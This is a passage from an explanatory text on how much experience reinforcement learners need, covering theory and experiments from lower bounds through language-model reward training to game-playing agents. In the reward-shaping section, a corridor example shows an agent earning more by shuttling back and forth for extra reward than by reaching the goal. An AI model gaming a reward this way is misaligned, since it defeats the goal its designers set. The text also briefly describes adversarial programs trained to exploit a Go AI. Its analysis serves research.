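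Neural networks don't treat states as unrelated, but even a good description of the inputs may not prevent the required experience from growing exponentially. Suppose a learner is given d features for every state and action, with a guarantee that a weighted sum of them comes close to the correct values. The learner then has to find only the d weights. Relatively few labelled examples could be enough for this, but Du and colleagues proved that a learner with only rewards may still need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon.

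The construction gives each leaf of the tree its own direction in a space of d dimensions. Only d directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly so. If the weights point in the direction of the rewarded leaf, the weighted sum is close to 1 for that leaf and close to 0 for all the others. A weighted sum of the features can therefore closely match the reward at every leaf. But to find the right weights, the learner has to find the reward, which it can only do by visiting leaves. Directions drawn at random almost always work, so the result doesn't depend on peculiar features. It also applies to neural networks, because a weighted sum is a simple neural network.

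That proof relies on the small error in the features. Earlier work had shown that a learner with perfect features needs few trials in an environment without randomness. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that perfect features are not enough in general. Even when the best policy's values are an exact weighted sum of the features, and a simulator lets the learner restart from any state, some problems with a huge number of actions need exponentially many trials. In those problems, the best action at the last step is better than the others by an exponentially small amount.

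*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) showed that the problem can remain hard even when this margin is large. A learner that has to play each episode from the beginning can still need exponentially many episodes. With the same large margin, a learner that can use a simulator to go back to a chosen state can learn from exponentially less experience.

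Under the stronger assumption that the features fit the values of every policy and not only the best one, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially, meaning as a fixed power of d, H and 1/ε. For years the known methods needed either a simulator or intractable computation. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gave a fast method for environments in which each action has a fixed result, though the rewards and starting states may vary. Its average shortfall drops below ε after roughly d²H⁶/ε² episodes, however many states there are. With ten features and the same H and ε as before, this is still 6.4 × 10¹¹ episodes, about 2,000 times the figure for the table with 100 states.

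Demonstrations reduce the experience a learner needs more than features do. Du and colleagues point out that if the best policy is a simple function of the features, a learner that can watch an expert needs polynomially many examples, while one that learns from rewards alone can need exponentially many.

### What the starting model contributes

Language models begin reward training more likely to take some actions than others. If a learner picks the right action at each step of the lock with probability 0.9, it succeeds about once in 8 attempts. At 0.5, it succeeds about once in a million attempts, and at 0.25, about once in 1.1 × 10¹².

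Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turned this observation into a theorem. They measure the starting model by its coverage coefficient, C, which is the largest ratio, across all possible answers, of the best policy's probability of giving an answer to the starting model's probability of giving it. If the best policy writes a certain proof 80% of the time and the starting model writes it once in 10,000 answers, C is at least 8,000. C is roughly the number of answers the starting model must generate before a good one appears.

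"Best" here means the best compromise between reward and a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If R is the range of the rewards, the penalty keeps C below e^(R/β). Foster and colleagues proved that an algorithm that gets its answers by sampling from the model must, in the worst case, draw on the order of C or e^(R/β) answers, whichever is smaller. This holds if the model has enough features and the algorithm doesn't score a fixed fraction of all possible answers. The proof uses a problem with one hidden good answer. The learner can find it either by searching through settings of the model's weights, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or by sampling from the starting model until the answer appears.

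This theorem bounds the number of answers the model must generate, and so the computing time, but not the number that someone must score. An algorithm called XPO, which favours unfamiliar answers, needs only about d²/ε² scores however poor the coverage is, although nobody has shown how to run it efficiently. Foster and colleagues' algorithm generates many answers but, in its first phase, requests scores only for those whose features differ enough from the ones already scored. With online DPO, a common method that scores whatever the current model writes, poor coverage can increase the number of scores needed as much as the number of answers generated.

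Exploring in smaller units can reduce the experience a learner needs. Under further assumptions, if the learner can restart from partial answers, the experience needed depends on coverage of each token rather than of the whole answer. In the lock with a probability of 0.5 per step, this would mean a separate factor of 2 at each of the 20 steps instead of a single factor of 2²⁰.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Coverage Principle* how the starting model gets its coverage. They prove that training a model to predict the next token tends to improve its coverage of the text it learns from, and can do so faster than it reduces the usual measure of prediction error. They also prove that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is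 thought to be necessary.

Small experiments fit this expectation. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quote, with a pass/fail reward. A model that began with a success rate of 3.5% reached 99.9%. One that began at 0.48% reached 10%, one that began at 0.31% reached 0.71%, and those that began at zero did not improve. The models also differ in other ways, so these figures don't show exactly how the starting rate affects the final rate, but the theory does predict that models starting at zero will stay there.

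Qu (2026) tested small language models in *Primitives and Paths* and found that some could reliably perform every part of a task but still failed to learn to combine them, because no complete solution ever appeared in training. A modest amount of supervised training on combinations made complete solutions possible, and reward training then produced large gains.

### Bonuses for exploration

The lock with visible progress needs 80 attempts only if the learner returns to its furthest point and tries something new there. An exploration bonus gives it a reason to do so. A simple version adds c/√n, for some constant c, to the reward for an action that the learner has tried n times in a given state. The average of n noisy results has an error typically proportional to 1/√n, so the bonus makes up for a possible underestimate. The learner then acts as if each action were about as good as the evidence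 still allows. If an action isn't actually good, trying it shrinks the bonus that made it look good. After 100 tries, the bonus is a tenth of what it was after the first.

Bonuses spread backwards through the value updates as rewards do, so an untried action at step 15 raises the value of the 14 steps that lead to it. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues report that BPI-UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm of this type, matches their lower bound.

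Counting works only if states repeat. An agent that sees through a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so the visit count n stays at 1 and the bonus is the same for every image. Methods for large problems, including the one by Ke and colleagues, replace the count with a measure of how well earlier data cover an action's features. In the lock that shows only the final result, a bonus can only prevent repeated attempts, which cuts the search by about half.

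### Shaping the reward

The other remedy is to add rewards along the way, but the agent may then learn to collect them instead of reaching the goal. Suppose that in the corridor of five squares, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for leaving s5, the agent can also step backwards and receives an extra 0.5 for every step to a higher-numbered square. Walking straight out is then no longer the best policy. From s1 it has a return of about 2.38, while shuttling between s1 and s2 forever has a return of about 2.63.

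In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that can't do this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for the end of an episode. A step from s to s′ then earns an additional

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner gains potential when it enters a promising state and pays it back when it leaves. Over an episode, the discounted extras add up to

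[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potentials cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. The three researchers also proved that if the designer knows nothing about the environment, no other form of extra reward that depends only on the step taken can guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

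Setting the corridor's potentials to its correct values (0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1) shows how much shaping can help. Each step forward now earns 0, and so does leaving s5. A step back from s3 to s2 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.15. The agent finds out immediately when it has gone the wrong way, so it can learn each of the five steps separately. A designer who knew the correct values wouldn't need the agent to learn. The theorem is useful because it holds for any potential, including a rough guess. A bad guess can slow learning by drawing the agent into a dead end, but it can't make staying there the best choice.

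The same cancellation makes this kind of shaping useless to a learner that learns only from the total reward. In GRPO, potential-based extra rewards would add the same constant to the total for every answer to a question, and subtracting the group's mean would remove it, so eight failed answers would still tie.

A designer can break such a tie only by letting partial success count in the total, which gives up the guarantee. Clay and colleagues did this with one competition mathematics problem, using a second language model to award credit for five steps of the solution. The success rate of the model they trained rose from 4% to 92% with partial credit, but only to 10% with a pass/fail reward. In their film-quote experiment, however, a model that had started with good coverage produced exact matches less often when it was rewarded for closeness to the quote than when the reward was pass/fail,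 probably because near misses received almost as much reward as exact matches.

### Hard problems and ordinary ones

A minimax lower bound describes the hardest problem in a class, and most problems people care about are probably not the hardest of their size. In Darwiche Domingues and colleagues' construction, the right choice improves the odds of success by only about two percentage points, so each candidate takes thousands of trials to assess. If the right choice always succeeded, a handful of trials would be enough. Steier notes that bounds fitted to a particular problem can be much smaller than worst-case bounds when the best policy is clearly better than the alternatives. In many tasks, the learner can also see partial progress without any help from a designer, as when a chess player wins a piece.

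Like the convergence proof for Q-learning, the favourable theorems don't automatically apply to neural networks. Steier warns that applying them to arbitrary features from a deep network can create false confidence. No theorem described here gives a useful estimate of how much experience a network needs to learn a video game from pixels, so researchers have to measure it.

Some real tasks match the worst case, a few of them by design. For example, a password check reports only whether the whole string is correct. Careful programmers also make the check take the same time for every wrong guess, because if it took longer when more of the leading characters were correct, an attacker could find those characters one at a time.

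## How much a single reward can teach, in calculation and in tests

A password check either accepts or rejects a guess. It rejects nearly every guess, so a guesser usually learns little from the result. Information theory measures this learning in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In general, learning that an event with probability p has happened yields −log₂ p bits, so a one-in-four event yields 2 bits and a certain event yields none.

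### Bits from an answer and bits from a verdict

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a teacher shows it the right answer, it gains −log₂ p bits. If it has to try an answer and then receives only a pass or a fail, the most it can gain on average is the binary entropy of p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The first term comes from passes and the second from fails. With p = 0.001, seeing the answer yields about 10 bits. A pass also yields about 10 bits, but it happens once in 1,000 attempts, and each fail yields only 0.0014 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits per attempt, roughly 870 times less than seeing the answer yields. With p = 0.5, both methods yield exactly 1 bit.

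| Chance of success | Bits from seeing the right answer | Average bits from a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The reward's figure in the last row is higher than the answer's because the two measure different things. The answer's 0.15 is the surprise when the likely answer turns out to be right, while the reward's 0.47 is an average over both results. On average, the answer contains at least as much information as the reward, because anyone who sees the right answer can work out whether their own attempt was correct.

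The first row is roughly where an untrained language model starts if it has to guess one token out of 100,000. If each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing (a rough assumption), the model makes the first three of its five tenfold improvements while each reward yields less than a tenth of a bit. Learning is also erratic when successes are this rare. At p = 0.001, about 99% of GRPO's groups of eight answers contain no success, and a rare success pushes the model hard towards everything in that answer, including features that didn't help it succeed.

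Reward training therefore works best on tasks the learner completes about half the time. Designers can approach that rate by starting with easier problems, by training the model on examples beforehand, or by matching a game-playing system against an equally strong opponent. The coverage theorem of Foster and colleagues leads to similar advice about the starting model.

The same arithmetic applies to the 20-step lock. Each step has four options, so the combination takes 40 bits to write down. A first random attempt yields about 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ bits on average. At that rate, learning 40 bits would take about 10¹² attempts, which is about the number of possible combinations.

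### Bits per token

A language model usually gets one reward for a whole answer, so longer answers require more computation for each bit of information the model learns. Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, estimated this computation in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compared it with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text and sees the right answer every time. Identifying one token from the whole vocabulary takes about 16 bits. Once the model knows how common each token is, the next token provides about 11 bits, and Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

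For reward training, he assumed answers of more than 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens per competition problem in its first version and 23,000 in a later one. At that length, a pass/fail reward supplies less than 1 bit per 10,000 generated tokens, at least 30,000 times less per token than pre-training. He guessed that a model writes about a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour and a half, which lowers the figure to less than 1 bit per million tokens.

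Ord stresses that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn less from either method. Partial credit could raise the limit for reward training, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of a finer score. Bits also differ in value, since much of the information in pre-training, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use. His best guess was that the shortage of information would make models narrower, with great skill in the areas companies chose to train and fewer unplanned gains elsewhere.

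### Can a shortage of bits explain poor returns?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns from more computing by comparing two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first model to write out long reasoning before answering. Both charts show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Giving the model 100 times more computing to think with at run time raises its score from about 20% to 80%, while giving it 100 times more reward training raises the score only from about 33% to 66%.

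In the first chart, scores rise 30 points with each tenfold increase in thinking. In the second, they rise about 16 points with each tenfold increase in reward training, so gaining the full 60 points would take nearly four such increases. Ord concluded that 10,000 times more reward training is worth about as much as 100 times more thinking. A later chart, which covers o1 and its successor o3, fits this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

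Ord noted that such poor returns fit the shortage of information, but a constant inefficiency can't produce them. Suppose a method's score after an amount of computing C is a + b log₁₀ C. A method that learns one ten-thousandth as much from each unit of computing would score

a + b log₁₀(C/10,000) = a − 4b + b log₁₀ C

The curve shifts right by four orders of magnitude, but its slope is still b. The slope falls only if the inefficiency gets worse during training.

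Longer answers could have this effect. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from rewards alone after pre-training, the average answer grew in roughly a straight line from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total computing grows with the square of that number. A hundred times more computing then allows only ten times more steps, which halves the slope. Ord estimates that a million times more reward training matches 100 times more pre-training, which implies a slope only a third as steep, so longer answers would explain only part of the shortfall.

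The measurements may not support such fine distinctions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the slopes come from a few data points and depend on details that outsiders can't see. It agrees that much of the benefit of reward training comes through longer answers. But it adds that reward training also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of thinking, so the benefit on those tasks can't be expressed as an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

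### Controlled studies of scaling

Better data come from researchers who ran the training themselves, though on a smaller scale than OpenAI. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, on mathematics problems. They described the success rate R after an amount of computing C with an S-shaped curve:

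R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing that gives half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, a tenth of C_mid gives 9% of the possible gain, ten times C_mid gives 91%, and 100 times gives 99%. The middle of such a curve looks like a straight line when each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase, so the ceiling can't be determined from the slope there.

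Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the results on held-out problems up to 100,000. Calculating the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the order of the problems or the scaling of the advantages mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling.

The effect of precision is hard to explain by the amount of information in each reward. A pass or fail could convey as much information after the change as before, yet the model learned more. In that experiment, at least, the limit was how well the training method used its rewards. Epoch AI also cites this study because its best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO.

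Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived both S-shaped and straight-line laws from a simplified model in which training changes how often a language model chooses each of its reasoning strategies. When they used fitted curves to predict results later in training, the reliability of the predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the domain tested. A slope measured on one mathematics competition may therefore not apply to other tasks. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and the best settings, such as the learning rate, follow power laws, changing as a fixed power of the amount of computing.

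The starting model also matters. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers 63 models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and fits a law in which learning efficiency varies with model size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports correlations of −0.93 to −0.99 between a model's prediction error after pre-training and its success rate after reward training. The correlation was stronger with more reward training. If rewards supplied most of what the models needed to know, one might expect more reward training to make the starting point matter less.

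### How small can the change be?

Researchers can test the information argument. If rewards supply few bits, a small change to the model should be enough to store everything it learns from them.

John Schulman and his colleagues tested this in 2025 with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction called an adapter. The correction to each table of weights is the product of two thin tables, which at rank 1, the smallest size, are a single column and a single row. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that rank-1 adapters matched training of all the weights when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from rewards on two sets of mathematics problems. The team tried a range of learning rates for each size so that a poor setting would not skew the comparison. In supervised training, however, small adapters fell behind once the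 data exceeded their capacity.

The team had predicted the result with a simple count. At no more than 1 bit per attempt, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter has 3 million parameters. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits. But the adapter result is a loose test of the count. At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold 48 million bits, 150 times the supposed maximum, so it would probably have passed even if each reward carried far more than 1 bit.

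Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains a short list of numbers and uses fixed random tables to spread their effect through the network, so that many layers can share the same few numbers. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on 7,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection.

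| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reward training | Accuracy after supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The thirteen parameters that raised the score by 15 points take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. That is a tiny fraction of the maximum of 90,000 bits supplied by three passes through the problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass.

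It is unclear how much mathematics those 208 bits contain. The same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in a second series of experiments with a different set-up, so some of the 15-point gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected way. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Gains were still large on harder tests. Across six sets of problems, training 196 parameters produced 87% of the improvement from training all the weights.

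The result also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Larger models needed smaller changes, which makes sense if the adapter selects among abilities the model already has. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics.

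### A guarantee from a short description

A change that takes few bits to describe has another advantage: it can't have memorised much of the training data. If it succeeds on hundreds of thousands of training problems, it should also succeed on new ones from the same source. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this idea into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's accuracy on new problems is no lower than its accuracy on the training problems minus

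(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers the model writes to each, and C is the number of bits that describe the change to the model. In the mathematics experiment, m was 456,285, n was 64, C was 7,726 and δ was 0.05. With these values, the formula subtracts about 8.6 percentage points. Scoring only a sample of the problems subtracts about two more. For an adapter of 3 million 16-bit parameters, the formula would subtract almost 680 points, leaving no guarantee.

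To get such a short description, Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher, a version of Qwen3.5-4B with a large adapter, on verifiable rewards. A student version with 3,984 trainable numbers then wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. Finally, they rounded every number to one of five levels. Storing the changes took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, so the longest would fit in a kilobyte, and the students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

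The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the untrained model in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Part of the largest gain, in database queries, may come from learning the format, because the untrained model got only about 5% of the queries right and a query counted only if it came in a strict format. The guarantee holds only for new problems from the same source as the training problems, and nobody has shown that changes to much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

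Tests across domains bear on Ord's guess about narrowness. Zhu and colleagues trained a student in one domain and tested it in another. In nine of the 12 combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was still above the untrained model's score. Training on mathematics left the guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 26 points above the untrained score, while training on database queries left it 4 points below on mathematics. So the skills are not completely separate, although four domains with checkable answers are a small part of the range Ord had in mind.

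The experiment also shows that a small change can be hard to find. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small student directly on rewards, without the teacher, its guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower on average. The changes it had to learn fitted in a kilobyte, but it found better ones when the teacher gave feedback on every token. The lock is an extreme case, because its combination fits in five bytes but takes about a trillion attempts to find.

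### Why a few bits might be enough

The speed at which language models improve with reward training is puzzling if rewards contain so little information. A few hundred or a few thousand steps can take a model from rarely completing a task to almost always completing it. Gains sometimes appear within ten steps, which is too few for comparable gains in pre-training.

One hypothesis is that the few bits are enough because they all concern the task. Pre-training supplies far more information, but most of it is about things like the next word in a sentence, and little of it helps with any particular task. A pass or fail depends on whether the model succeeded, so over many attempts the features of an answer that affect success keep receiving credit, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel. Morris and colleagues propose a similar explanation for why, with 13 parameters, supervised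 training did worse than reward training. They suggest that supervised training has to store a demonstration's irrelevant details along with its useful ones.

On this view, the important number is how many bits the learner still lacks. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) formalizes this as the "bit-equivalent" of a level of reward, the average amount of information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that earns that much. Depending on the environment, a large reward may take almost no information, or even a small one may take a great deal. A pre-trained model that can already do algebra may lack only a few hundred bits. A network that starts from random weights must learn everything from experience, including how to see the board or read the question, and learning all of that from reward alone would be very slow.

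This is still a hypothesis. Its supporters argue that supervised training on a model's own successful answers works less well than reward training, even though it has a target for every token. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, REINFORCE's update for freshly written answers is exactly supervised training on the successful ones. Any difference must therefore come from something else, such as the use of failed answers or how recently the model wrote the successful ones.

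A cleaner experiment would hold the success rate fixed and vary the number of missing bits. Researchers could invent 250 words and randomly assign each word one of 16 labels. The full list contains 1,000 bits, so no method could reliably learn it from fewer than 1,000 pass/fail rewards. The researchers could then choose a second task on which the same model also succeeds one time in 16 but already has the necessary skills. The hypothesis predicts that reward training will be much faster on the second task, so equal speeds would be strong evidence against it.

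Another experiment could test whether irrelevant tokens hold supervised training back. Researchers would train one copy of a model on every token of a set of solutions and another only on the tokens that affect whether the answer is right. If the hypothesis is correct, the second copy should need fewer steps and a smaller adapter.

### What the bit counts leave out

The limit of 1 bit per episode applies to the reward, but an agent can also learn from what it observes. A failed program may produce an error message that identifies the faulty line. In Zhu and colleagues' database task, the model could run up to four exploratory queries and see the results before giving its final answer. Temporal-difference learning uses observations directly. In the corridor, value could spread back only because the agent saw which square came next. A system that learns to predict its observations can learn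 at every step, even if it never receives a reward.

Search can also produce training targets with more information than a pass or fail. A game-playing program that knows the rules can look ahead from a position, compare thousands of continuations and work out how promising each legal move is. It can then train its network on these ratings at each move, instead of waiting for one result at the end of the game.

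Strictly speaking, the search adds no information about the game, because the rules already determine the best move in every position. Measured in bits, anyone who has read the rules of chess has nothing left to learn about perfect play. They still need computation to find the best moves, and bits don't measure computation.

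## Experiments with systems that start from nothing in games and simulated worlds

Researchers have mostly used games to find out how much experience a network with random weights needs, because games have built-in scoring and a computer can play them continuously. A system that starts from nothing has had no earlier training and no examples of human play. Its designers still choose its inputs, possible actions and learning rule, and in board games they usually program the game's rules too.

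### From backgammon to Dota

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon in the early 1990s and described it in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). A small neural network took in the backgammon board as 198 numbers and estimated the chance of winning. The program played both sides, trying every legal move for each dice roll and choosing the one with the best estimate. It corrected the network by temporal-difference learning. At first the games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, until one side won almost by accident. After about 300,000 games, the program matched the best earlier ones. Tesauro then added hand-made features of the position. A later version, trained on 1.5 million games, lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

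DeepMind's deep Q-network learned from only the screen and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Silver and colleagues reported in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015) that they trained it separately on 49 Atari games, using the same design and settings for each. Each game took 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. In 29 of the games, the network reached more than 75% of the score of a professional games tester who had practised for about two hours.

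In March 2016, as Plaat recounts, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players, 4–1. AlphaGo had begun by imitating human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which began with the rules and a network with random weights. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network's current estimates. The network learned to predict the moves that this search examined most often and the winner of the game. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

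The team also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network was better at guessing what a professional would play, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2018, applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It trained on chess for nine hours, playing 44 million games on thousands of processors. It then played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 games and losing 6.

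OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes. Each player's controller makes around 20,000 decisions per game, and no program can search that far ahead. In April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI estimated that the system had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months. The system had more help than AlphaGo Zero. Its designers chose a reward that included gold, kills and other signs of progress, hand-written scripts decided which items to buy, and the match used 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

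### An opponent of equal strength

These board-game programs and OpenAI Five all learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. Child's version of MENACE lost to a perfect opponent so often that it ran out of beads. Self-play avoids this problem because a copy is exactly as strong as the learner. If draws are rare, the learner wins about half its games, and at even odds each result gives the maximum of 1 bit of information.

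Game results quickly become less informative as the gap in skill between the players grows. Under the Elo rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win only about 9% of the time, and one rated 800 points below about 1%. In self-play, the opponent improves whenever the learner does, so the games stay close from the first random moves until the learner is better than any human teacher.

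Playing evenly matched opponents doesn't guarantee steady progress. A learner can cycle through strategies, like a rock-paper-scissors player who learns to beat rock, then paper, then scissors, and then has to learn to beat rock again. To prevent this, OpenAI Five played about a fifth of its games against older versions of itself. Self-play also leaves gaps in what a learner knows, because it sees only the positions that it and its copies reach. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to exploit KataGo, a very strong self-taught Go program. The programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat them.

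### Seventy decisions to the first key

Self-play doesn't help in a game without an opponent. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope, avoid a rolling skull and climb up again to reach a key, which gives the first points. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, say that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions. The 2015 network scored zero, while *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists a human reference score of 4,182.

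It explored by choosing random actions, at first on every step and later on one step in ten. With 18 possible actions, a particular random sequence of 70 comes up once in about 10⁸⁸ attempts. Many different sequences reach the key, so the real odds are far better, but Joe also dies if he falls too far or touches the skull. Until the first reward arrives, the network has nothing to learn from, as with the lock that shows only the final result. In Breakout, random play knocks out a brick or two in most games, so the network can start learning at once.

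Ecoffet, Huizinga, Lehman and colleagues solved the game with a method called Go-Explore, in *First return, then explore* (2021). They argued that exploring agents fail for two reasons. An agent may lose track of a promising area before it has finished with it, and the random actions it uses to explore may prevent it from getting back there. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached. To decide what counts as a place, it shrinks each screen to a tiny, coarse image and treats screens with the same image as one. It then repeats four steps:

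1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring those it has rarely chosen.
2. Return there by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, along with the route to each.

The random actions now have to succeed only over the short distance from one known place to the next. The saved routes would fail if anything unexpected happened, so a second phase trains a network on the best ones until it can play them reliably under changed conditions.

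This produced an average score of about 43,000. When the archive used facts about the game, such as Joe's position and the room number, the average rose above 1.7 million, beyond the human record of 1.2 million. The method used billions of frames, each billion equal to more than six months of play. Another version, which also used facts about the game, learned to walk back to each place instead of restoring a saved game. It averaged about 98,000, so restoring saved games is useful but not essential.

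Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, has no saved games and no facts about the game. It looks for features of its observations that change slowly as it plays, because these tend to distinguish regions that are hard to travel between, such as two rooms. For each feature, it learns one skill that raises the feature's value and one that lowers it. It can then choose a skill as a single decision, which cuts the route to the first key from about 70 decisions to a handful. Using skills learned in the first room, it also climbed ropes and avoided skulls in rooms it had never entered.

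Across ten Atari games known for slow progress, Wayfarer's median score after 200 million frames was 69% of the human score. In Private Eye, where reaching an important item takes about 600 decisions, one of Wayfarer's skills reached it after 6% of the training. Exploration can also teach an agent to move around competently long before it finds a reward. In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned to jump holes and cross a deadly puddle, but Lintunen and Machado know of no agent of its kind that has finished the game with a positive score.

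### Learning Atari in two hours

Another line of research uses games that are easy to explore but limits how much the system can play. The Atari 100K benchmark allows 400,000 frames per game. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) notes that this is 111 minutes, roughly as long as the human tester practiced. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the tester gets 1. For comparison, *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports a median score of 0.12 for the deep Q-network after 10 million frames, about 46 hours of play.

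*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported a median human-normalized score of 1.29 and a mean of 2.43 after less than two hours of play per game. The system beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. It learns to predict each action's reward and next state, then uses those predictions to search ahead, much as AlphaGo Zero searched using the real rules of Go.

BBF, an agent built by Schwarzer and colleagues, gets good results without search by learning from each frame more often. It makes eight updates per decision, while the deep Q-network made one update every four decisions. This much repetition would normally make a network fit its early experience too closely, so BBF periodically moves its weights part of the way back towards random values. It also learns to predict its own future internal descriptions of the screen, so it can learn even when the score doesn't change.

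These methods use more computing so that they need less experience. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. With two updates per decision, a setting that requires less computing, the average of the middle half of scores rose from 0.84 to 0.96, for about eight times the computing. Enlarging a single network to a similar total size lowered the score to 0.72.

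Scores varied widely between games, which the averages don't show. In Asterix, EfficientZero V2 scored 61,810 against 8,503 for the human tester, but in Private Eye it scored 100 against 69,571, and in Freeway it scored 0. The benchmark, which leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, is also lenient because, as Feigenbaum and colleagues point out, its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory.

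### Practising in imagination

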